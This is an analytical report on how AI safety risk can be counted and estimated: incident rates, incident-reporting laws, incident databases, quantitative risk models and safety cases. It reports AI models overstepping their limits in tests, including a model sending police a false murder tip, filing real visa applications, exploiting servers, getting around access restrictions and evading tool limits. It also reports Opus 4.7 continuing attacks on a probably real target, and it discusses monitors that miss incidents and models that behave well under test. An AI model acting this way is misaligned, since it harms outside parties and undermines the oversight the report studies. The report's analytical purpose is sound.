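The choice of exposure can change the result even more. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. A wider search of 481 million transcripts raised the count to four, or one in 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the models had not become any safer. The wider search presumably included a vast number of transcripts in which Claude could not have reached the internet. The smaller denominator is better for a supervisor who wants to know how often models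 misbehave when they have the opportunity.

Sessions are a poor unit for a similar reason. A session may be a question about a recipe or an agent working for eight hours with access to a company's servers. A developer could lower its rate by splitting long sessions into short ones or by attracting more users who ask simple questions. Agent hours would be a better unit for loss of control, and the number of users might be better for harms such as encouraging self-harm.

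The definition of an incident needs just as much care. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, which could count as one incident or four.

Automatic monitoring can produce a rate directly because the software checks and counts every response. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarizes such figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Both figures leave out any cases the monitor missed.

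### How aviation and nuclear power count

American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, and of listed lesser events such as a fire in flight. The authorities also know how many hours and flights the airlines operate, so they can calculate rates. But accidents cluster around takeoff and landing, so a rate per hour makes airlines that fly long distances look safer than a rate per flight does.

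Nuclear plants must report emergencies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour and many lesser events within four or eight hours. Serious accidents are too rare for their rate to be very informative, so the Commission also studies precursors, events that could have led to one if more had gone wrong.

The best argument for studying near misses comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open in September 1977. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at 9% of full power, they found the stuck valve in about 20 minutes, and the core was not damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be disastrous elsewhere, but no new instructions reached other plants. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island while the reactor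 was near full power. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

Since 1979 the Commission has calculated how likely each such event was to damage the reactor's core. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. If the other had a 2% chance of failing, and the staff then had a 5% chance of not restoring power in time, the chance of core damage was 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. The Commission treats anything above one in a million as a precursor, and one in 1,000 as a significant one. Ten events at one in 1,000 are more worrying than a hundred at one in a million, but a plain count would make the hundred look worse.

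This works because engineers know which barriers remain and have records of how often each one fails. No one has comparable figures for the barriers that remain when an AI agent escapes from a test environment. Supervisors of AI could list those barriers, but for now they could not confidently estimate the chance that all of them would fail.

Aviation also has a voluntary system for reporting minor errors. NASA, which cannot punish anyone, has run it since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to submit them. So even an industry with excellent statistics uses voluntary reports to find hazards and compulsory ones to measure rates.

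### What AI developers must report

Reporting rules for AI are new, and they differ in what counts as an incident and how soon a developer must report it.

| Rule | What developers report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
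| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| White House statement of October 2026 | Incidents involving their models | Federal task force and those affected | "Immediately" |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classes an incident as critical if someone is hurt or killed because a developer lost control of a model, or because an outsider stole or tampered with one. An incident is also critical if a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion. The only near miss that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

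If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The law does not require a figure for exposure, so California could count incidents but not calculate their rate from these reports, even if every developer complied fully.

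The public can't request the individual reports. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025). Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The first annual report on incidents is due January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the state did not have to publish any totals in 2026. The totals will be anonymous, so they can't be used to compare developers.

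New York's legislators modeled the final version of their law largely on California's. Narayan suggests that states could share the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would at least give each state a fuller count.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. Providers have two days to report their model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

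The Hugging Face case shows that whether an incident must be reported depends on how each jurisdiction defines a reportable incident. Californian officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organization. The difference is probably partly because the European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when no one is hurt. GovAI also points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. A database of such reports could therefore record incidents without establishing their causes.

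The federal rule is the broadest and the least precise. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told all AI companies that reporting was "not optional". The statement did not specify the penalties (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

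### What the public databases count

Until official totals appear, incident counts have to come from public databases. The AI Incident Database collects news stories and other public accounts and groups those about the same event. The monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses software to find AI incidents in the news. It also tracks hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

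Neither count is a rate, because no one knows the exposure or the share of events that reach the press. A rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that more journalists cover it. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent break-ins only because developers, victims, independent researchers or government testers disclosed them. A developer that publishes its failures will therefore have more entries in the database than one that doesn't.

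The entries also vary widely in seriousness. One incident in the AI Incident Database concerns a court filing by Anthropic that gave the wrong titles and authors for articles. In another entry, Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. Each counts as one incident in the yearly totals, which mostly reflect how much people are writing about AI. The incident databases are useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong, and a supervisor could use them to decide what to ask developers about.

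### The false murder tip and the visa forms

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of things Anthropic's models did on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude used basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools.

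The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

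In another test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that, according to Hoefer. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way.

Most of the cases were near misses, and nobody was hurt. The police department's system had marked the email about the tip as spam, and the State Department processed none of the applications. Anthropic called the real-world impact of all the cases minimal and rated them much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer.

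Anthropic was slow to find these incidents. The model sent the tip on July 18, and the company discovered it in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Publication took another 11 days. Curi and colleagues report that one visa application dated from May and the other 19 from August. Like the early event at Davis-Besse, the first application was harmless and useful only if someone learned from it. Anthropic could probably have prevented the other 19 if anyone had noticed it promptly.

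California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so the 72 days before discovery would not have breached it even if the cases had met the state's threshold. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms on October 8, at least eight days after finding them in late September, which would have met California's deadline but missed a 72-hour one.

The report gives examples but omits the total for each kind of behavior and any estimate of how many cases the search of the logs missed. It also omits the number of test runs with live internet access, which matters because 20 visa applications in 2,000 runs would be an alarming 1%, while 20 in 2 million would be one in 100,000. It's unclear whether the 20 applications should count as 20 incidents or as one badly designed test. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in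 their systems. Those are fair reasons not to publish the names, but Anthropic could give them and the missing figures to a supervisor in confidence.

Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. This was a sensible precaution, but it will make later counts misleading. Models that can't reach a real website can't submit a false form on one, so the number of incidents in these tests should drop close to zero even if the models are as likely to misbehave as before. Only a rate per run with live access would show the lack of data, because with no such runs the rate would be undefined instead of zero.

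### Careful companies look worse

Anthropic searched its logs, found the cases and reported them. In response, the task force condemned the "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". A company that had never searched its logs would have faced less criticism that October. If supervisors penalize companies based on the number of incidents, the easiest way to lower that number is to stop searching.

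Protected reporting, as in NASA's system for pilots, would reduce this problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the task force urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Pilots get no such protection for accidents or deliberate violations, and reporting an incident shouldn't shield AI companies from all consequences either. The penalty should fall mainly on companies that hide an incident or report it late.

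Supervisors could also test detection. Auditors could plant 50 fake incidents in a developer's logs without telling the staff who monitor them. If developer A's staff and software find 40, their estimated detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. A's reported rate of 1.2 per billion would then correspond to a true rate of between 1.3 and 1.8, which is precise enough to compare with B's. If A detected 10% of incidents, it would probably find about five of the 50.

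Another method compares two monitors. Suppose one finds 30 real incidents and the other finds 20, including 10 that the first also found. The second monitor caught a third of the first one's incidents, so it probably catches about a third of all incidents. Its 20 finds therefore imply a total of about 60, of which the two monitors found 40. The estimate is too low if both monitors miss the same kinds of incident, which is likely if both are AI models with similar training. Planted incidents have a related weakness, because auditors can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

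The time a developer takes to detect an incident is a useful measure. It needs no count of sessions, it is easy to understand, and a shorter time limits the damage. But developers can calculate it only for incidents they find, so a developer that never finds the difficult ones will have an excellent average. A thorough search of old logs, like Anthropic's, makes the average worse because it finds incidents that had gone unnoticed. Planted incidents solve this problem too, since the auditor knows when each one began and can count those that nobody finds.

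Detection can improve quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A separate search of recent tests found faulty settings that models had used, though without compromising any outside system. Outsiders would never have heard about these near misses, and a supervisor should want more such reports, at least for the first few years.

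### Small harms and large ones

Even a perfect record on small incidents may be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. The injury rate mostly reflected slips, falls and similar accidents, which have different causes from explosions.

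AI supervisors would do better to count events that share steps with a catastrophe, such as a model escaping from a test, attacking a real system or hiding what it has done. A count of wrong citations and rude chatbots would mislead them. The details of each event matter more than the total. In its follow-up on the summer's break-ins, Anthropic stressed that its models had acted alone, had kept to the exercises they were given and had never tried to conceal evidence. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had coordinated. But according to the AI Incident Database, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognizing that its target was probably real. A supervisor could require every report to cover these points, so that the developer's own judgment of severity isn't the only one on record.

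With biological weapons, there may be no small incidents that resemble a large one. An incident rate of zero could mean that a model is safe, or that it is very dangerous but no capable attacker has used it yet.

Models may also change before a supervisor can measure their incident rates precisely. Measuring a rate to within about 20% either way takes roughly 100 incidents. At developer B's rate of 4 per billion sessions, that means 25 billion sessions, or 25 days for a service with a billion sessions a day. Rates of rare events in testing are much harder to measure. At the rate Anthropic found in July, 100 incidents would take about 4.7 million test runs, 33 times as many as it reviewed, and Anthropic would be testing different models by the time it finished.

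Pooling incidents across several models helps if the cause lies with the developer rather than one model. All four incidents that Anthropic found occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a faulty setting gave the models internet access. Anthropic could correct that setting for every later model after a single incident, without waiting to estimate an incident rate.

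## Risk models that estimate expected harm

A risk model is meant to estimate how much harm AI will do in the coming year, which neither test scores nor incident records can show. It lists the steps between an AI model's abilities and a harm, and assigns a number to each step.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt four cyberattacks a year. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected damage, meaning the average over many imagined years, is:

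50 × 4 × 10% × $5 million = $100 million a year

Now suppose that AI draws in ten more groups, gives each group time for six attempts and raises the success rate to 13%:

60 × 6 × 13% × $5 million = $234 million a year

In this scenario AI adds $134 million a year. Anyone who doubts the result can point to the number they would change.

### From a scenario to a distribution

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, turns this kind of sum into a six-step procedure.

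The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The team's lists produced 560 combinations for cybercrime alone, so the team kept only those that were realistic, common in the past or especially likely to benefit from AI.

They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of getting through each stage of the attack, and the damage. Splitting an attack into stages shows which stage holds attackers back. But an expert who makes a single overall judgment of whether hackers can enter a network will consider some ways in that a detailed list would leave out.

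The third step is to estimate a baseline without AI from crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To test the review, the team sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of them deliberately wrong, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

Next, they choose benchmarks whose tasks they can rank by difficulty, and ask experts how an AI's performance on those tasks would affect the scenario. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to produce a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest that its AI could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and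 the crime in question.

In the last step, a computer picks a value for each input from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible harm. Banks ran similar simulations in their operational-risk models, but based them mostly on recorded losses.

Experts can be wrong in predictable ways. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who overestimates a risk because of a recent, well-publicized failure, and recommends treating expert opinion as a starting point and updating it with data. Suppose the experts' 13% estimate deserves as much weight as 20 observed attempts, and a trial then records 8 successes in 30 attempts. The combined estimate is (2.6 + 8) ÷ 50, or 21%, which raises the expected damage from $234 million to about $380 million.

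### How small doubts multiply

If the number of groups, the number of attempts and the success rate could each be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be as low as $29 million (an eighth of $234 million, if all three are too high) or as high as $1.9 billion (eight times $234 million, if all three are too low).

Independent errors would partly cancel out. If each input has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two, the usual formula gives the result a 95% chance of being within a factor of 3.3, or between about $70 million and $780 million.

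But the errors probably aren't independent. A model that makes attacks more successful is also likely to attract more attackers, a link that Murray and colleagues leave out for simplicity. If the developer's tests understate the model's capabilities, every input based on them will be too low.

Modeling such links takes a lot of information. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that five inputs form ten pairs that might be correlated, while ten inputs form 45. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, can represent these links. But for an event with ten yes-or-no causes, modelers may have to estimate 1,024 separate probabilities.

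Rare disasters are another problem. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 hits something vital and costs $10 billion. At about 47 successful attacks a year, this would happen roughly once in 21 years, but it would add $468 million to expected annual damage, twice as much as all the ordinary attacks together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks, and they recommend modeling them separately.

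### Nine cyberattack models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. In seven of the nine, the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage.

Only one of the nine models went to a panel of human experts. It concerns ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. The baseline was:

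10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Even this baseline depended on judgment. One security company's figures implied an average ransom about four times as large as another's.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Some of that difference is inevitable, because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. But their disagreement about quantities also grew with the assumed ability of the AI, so the estimates were least certain for the models that a supervisor would worry about most.

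An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's should usually give a wide range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38, and it ran from 0.08 to 0.8 for individual experts, which suggests that some were too sure of unusual answers. One expert, whose figure for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the baseline, may have overlooked the baseline.

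For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asking it the same kinds of questions. On the ransomware model, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

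The simulated experts' own range for ransomware already spanned a factor of 200. With the AI of late 2025, the middle 90% of results ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. The most likely value, $103 million, was almost the same as the baseline, but it is a poor summary because a 5% chance of more than $1.75 billion adds at least $87 million to the average by itself.

In two of the nine models, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. However, the experts also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. A supervisor who saw only the totals might have concluded that AI was making government espionage less harmful.

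The benchmarks also only loosely matched what they were used to estimate. To estimate how AI affects ransom negotiations, the team used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because some of them involve encryption. The team assumed that attackers had full access to the AI and that defenders made no improvements in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the 200-fold range alone justifies that advice.

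Simulated experts cost little to use and may improve as models do. But Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI to estimate the danger of AI could be circular, particularly if later models can infer what the estimates are for.

### How nuclear regulators came to use core damage frequency

Nuclear engineers had a similar argument about their own risk estimates half a century ago. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from a failure and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

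The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary also said that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many.

The Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

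The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Three Mile Island involved both. The study's ranking of the dangers was therefore useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt.

The Commission returned to the method gradually. In 1986 it set safety goals, including one that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of accidental death. It later adopted a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a supporting target. From 1988 it had each plant search for its own weak points. A 1995 policy encouraged wider use of risk estimates, but as a complement to the older rules on backup systems and engineering margins.

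Under guidance from 1998, the Commission will consider a plant change that raises core damage frequency by less than one in a million a year, even if the operator hasn't calculated the plant's total frequency. For an increase of up to one in 100,000 a year, the operator must show that the total stays below one in 10,000. The Commission normally refuses larger increases. Any change must also keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection.

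In roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, five power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The 1975 estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years would have predicted one. This isn't a fair test, because the study covered only American plants. But the same tsunami caused all three failures at Fukushima, which shows how wrong a calculation can be if it treats failures as independent.

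### What AI lacks by comparison

Core damage is convenient to estimate because it comes before any harm to the public. Engineers can agree that a core has melted without agreeing on how many people would die as a result. AI supervisors could look for similar intermediate events, such as the theft of a dangerous model's files or an agent running on computers that its developer doesn't control.

Estimating how often harmful events will happen is much harder for an AI system than for a reactor. Engineers can combine the recorded failure rates of a reactor's parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network can't be divided into such parts, and compares the task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

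Their solution is to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten, and to record the reasons for each choice. They also start from what the AI system can do and trace where that might lead, which may reveal dangers that a list of familiar attacks would miss. Murray and colleagues say this could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Bands reflect uncertainty better than a precise figure does, but multiplying them produces a very wide range. Suppose the chance that a dangerous ability exists is between 10% and 100%, the chance that someone misuses it is between 1% and 10%, and the chance that the misuse causes a disaster is between 0.1% and 1%. The combined chance is then between one in a million and one in 1,000. That range might be enough to decide which danger to study first, but a supervisor could not base a limit on it.

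Cybercrime is the easiest risk to model, because it causes losses every year and security specialists share a standard catalogue of the steps in an attack. As of September 2026, Jackson and colleagues had found no equivalent catalogue for biological weapons or loss of control.

Researchers have made some estimates for biology. Luca Righetti of GovAI asked how the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would change if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A laboratory trial can help measure the change in ability, but not how many people would try to start an epidemic, and attacks are too rare to estimate that number well.

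Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline without AI in the usual sense. The comparison would have to be with an earlier model, whose clean record is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

### How much risk is acceptable

Someone has to decide how much risk is too much before even a good estimate can settle whether a company may release a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which developers already use, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm.

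Other industries have such risk thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds are defined in terms of the harm itself. But they find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on, and recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

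In the cyberattack example, suppose the limit is $300 million a year. The 60 groups make a total of 360 attempts, each of which would cause $5 million in damage if it succeeded. Experts might expect 11% of attempts to succeed with a model that can do only an easy hacking task, 13% with one that can do a medium task and 20% with one that can do a hard task. The expected damage is then $198 million, $234 million and $360 million. The supervisor would therefore require stronger protections before release for any model that can do the hard task, and testers would only have to check whether a model can do that task.

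Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. However, it gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk, much as capital rules gave German banks a reason to underestimate defaults. A risk model may have a dozen inputs that a developer could skew to lower the estimate.

The rule must also specify which part of the distribution the limit applies to. Under a limit of $500 million, the central estimate of $234 million would pass, but the upper end of about $780 million would fail. Jackson and colleagues suggest using cautious, upper-end estimates to enforce limits. Rougher estimates may be good enough for choosing between safeguards.

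The EU's Code of Practice leaves most of these decisions to developers. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for signatories to use methods that are usually at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define that term for risk modeling and that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is.

Signatories normally set their own tiers for each major risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories define the tiers mainly by capability, though they can add estimates of risk. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.

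The Code also lets developers express their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely". This is reasonable when the evidence won't support a number, but it makes the safety margin hard to check. If an estimate might be too low by a factor of 3.3, a developer with a limit of $300 million should act when its estimate reaches about $90 million, but there is no similar calculation for "moderate". Two developers could also give the same model different ratings and both comply.

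METR (2025) published an example safety framework, based mainly on the Code, with a section on risk tiers. METR added that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Numbers can also look more meaningful than they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's framework, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a frequent nuisance can get the same score as an unlikely catastrophe.

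### Adding deaths to dollars

The nine cyberattack models measure harm only in money, which makes their results easy to compare. But an attack on a hospital can also kill patients, and a supervisor would want an estimate of those deaths too.

Governments sometimes convert deaths into money. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued each death prevented at about $13 million in weighing the costs and benefits of safety rules. Suppose a supervisor uses that figure, and AI adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $13 billion, more than 50 times the damage in the cyberattack example. If the chance is really one in a million, the figure falls to $130 million. The combined total would therefore depend mostly on the probability of a pandemic, which is the hardest number to estimate, and good data on cybercrime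 would hardly affect it.

Very different dangers can also have the same average. One certain death a year and a one-in-a-million annual chance of a million deaths have the same expected toll, but few people would regard them as the same risk. Regulators often handle this by setting several limits, with a lower permitted frequency for larger disasters.

AI supervisors could likewise set separate limits for deaths, financial damage and loss of control. They would still have to decide which to address first when money or staff are short, but they would make that choice openly instead of hiding it in a rate for converting one kind of harm into another.

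### Comparing changes

Risk models are more reliable for comparisons than for totals, because some errors cancel out. If an attack causes $10 million in damage instead of the assumed $5 million, both results in the example double, but the damage with AI is still 2.34 times the damage without it.

The same is true when a developer chooses between safeguards. Suppose one safeguard would cut the attempts per group from six to four, and another would cut the success rate from 13% to 10%. The first reduces the expected damage to $156 million and the second to $180 million. The first is better regardless of the number of groups or the damage from each successful attack, as long as neither safeguard changes them.

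Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models give different estimates of total expected harm but the same ranking of safeguards, a supervisor can be more confident in the ranking. If the rankings differ too, the supervisor can find the assumption responsible and ask for better evidence on it.

Comparisons don't help with scenarios that no one has thought of. Several models might rank the same safeguard best against nine kinds of attack, but it might do nothing against a tenth that they all omit. Leaving out scenarios also makes the total too low, so Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many current estimates as lower bounds on the overall risk. An estimate may still be too high, though, if the inputs for the included scenarios are too high.

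A supervisor could still ask every developer to submit its risk model, with the evidence for each input, and have an independent team change the inputs and rerun the model. Some of the workshop's experts favored having the developer build the first version and outsiders challenge it. They also thought the risk model should be updated when new evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule.

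Parts of a risk model can also be tested before any disaster. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before the results come in from trials that compare people working with and without AI. For example, the biology trial in summer 2025 would have been enough to correct a risk model that assumed the AI of the time tripled a beginner's chance of completing the core laboratory tasks.

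## Safety cases and what in them can be counted

Even with a good risk model, the developer has to argue that the evidence justifies releasing an AI model. A safety case is that argument written out in full. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after explosions and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Engineers also write them for cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings.

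A safety case isn't a number, but a supervisor could count some of its parts.

### From the main claim to the evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the developer has grounds to trust the model despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as the model version in use and which safeguards are on.

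Goemans and colleagues published a safety case template for cyber risk the same year. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of it. The template's top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It is supported by the claims that the system would not give real attackers useful help with conventional attacks, even without its safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

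Capability tests can provide evidence for the first claim, but they cannot cover attacks that no one has thought of. For new types of AI-enabled attack, the template therefore relies on a claim that the developer could detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim depends on three smaller ones, including that monitoring would detect the attack within a day.

Someone may then object that the monitoring is too slow. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, because it would defeat the claim if correct. Until the developer answers it, the one-day claim counts as unsupported, and so do the seven-day claim, the claim about new attacks and the top claim.

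The developer can also accept a remaining doubt after assessing how much risk it adds. Barrett and colleagues tried this with the monitoring claim and found the reasoning circular. To assess the risk of slow detection, they needed to know how likely and how harmful a new kind of attack would be, but the template relied on monitoring because no one could estimate that. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack no one foresaw.

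### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them

Anthropic's original policy tied each capability level to a fixed set of protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on arguments. It recommends that any developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong case that the risk is contained, but Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting all of these recommendations if competitors ignore them.

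Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one describes the threats, the evidence and the protections, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings looks most like a safety case, with eight main claims and a list of ways the argument could be wrong. One claim is that severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Each line of evidence alone is only enough to call such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

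Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start out even, and each line of evidence cuts them by a factor of three. Four independent lines would reduce the probability to about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). But a model that recognized tests and behaved well during them could undermine more than one line at once. If the four lines were worth only two independent ones, the probability would be 10%.

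Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A supervisor can tell that the rating got worse, but not whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also applies this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the case is good enough.

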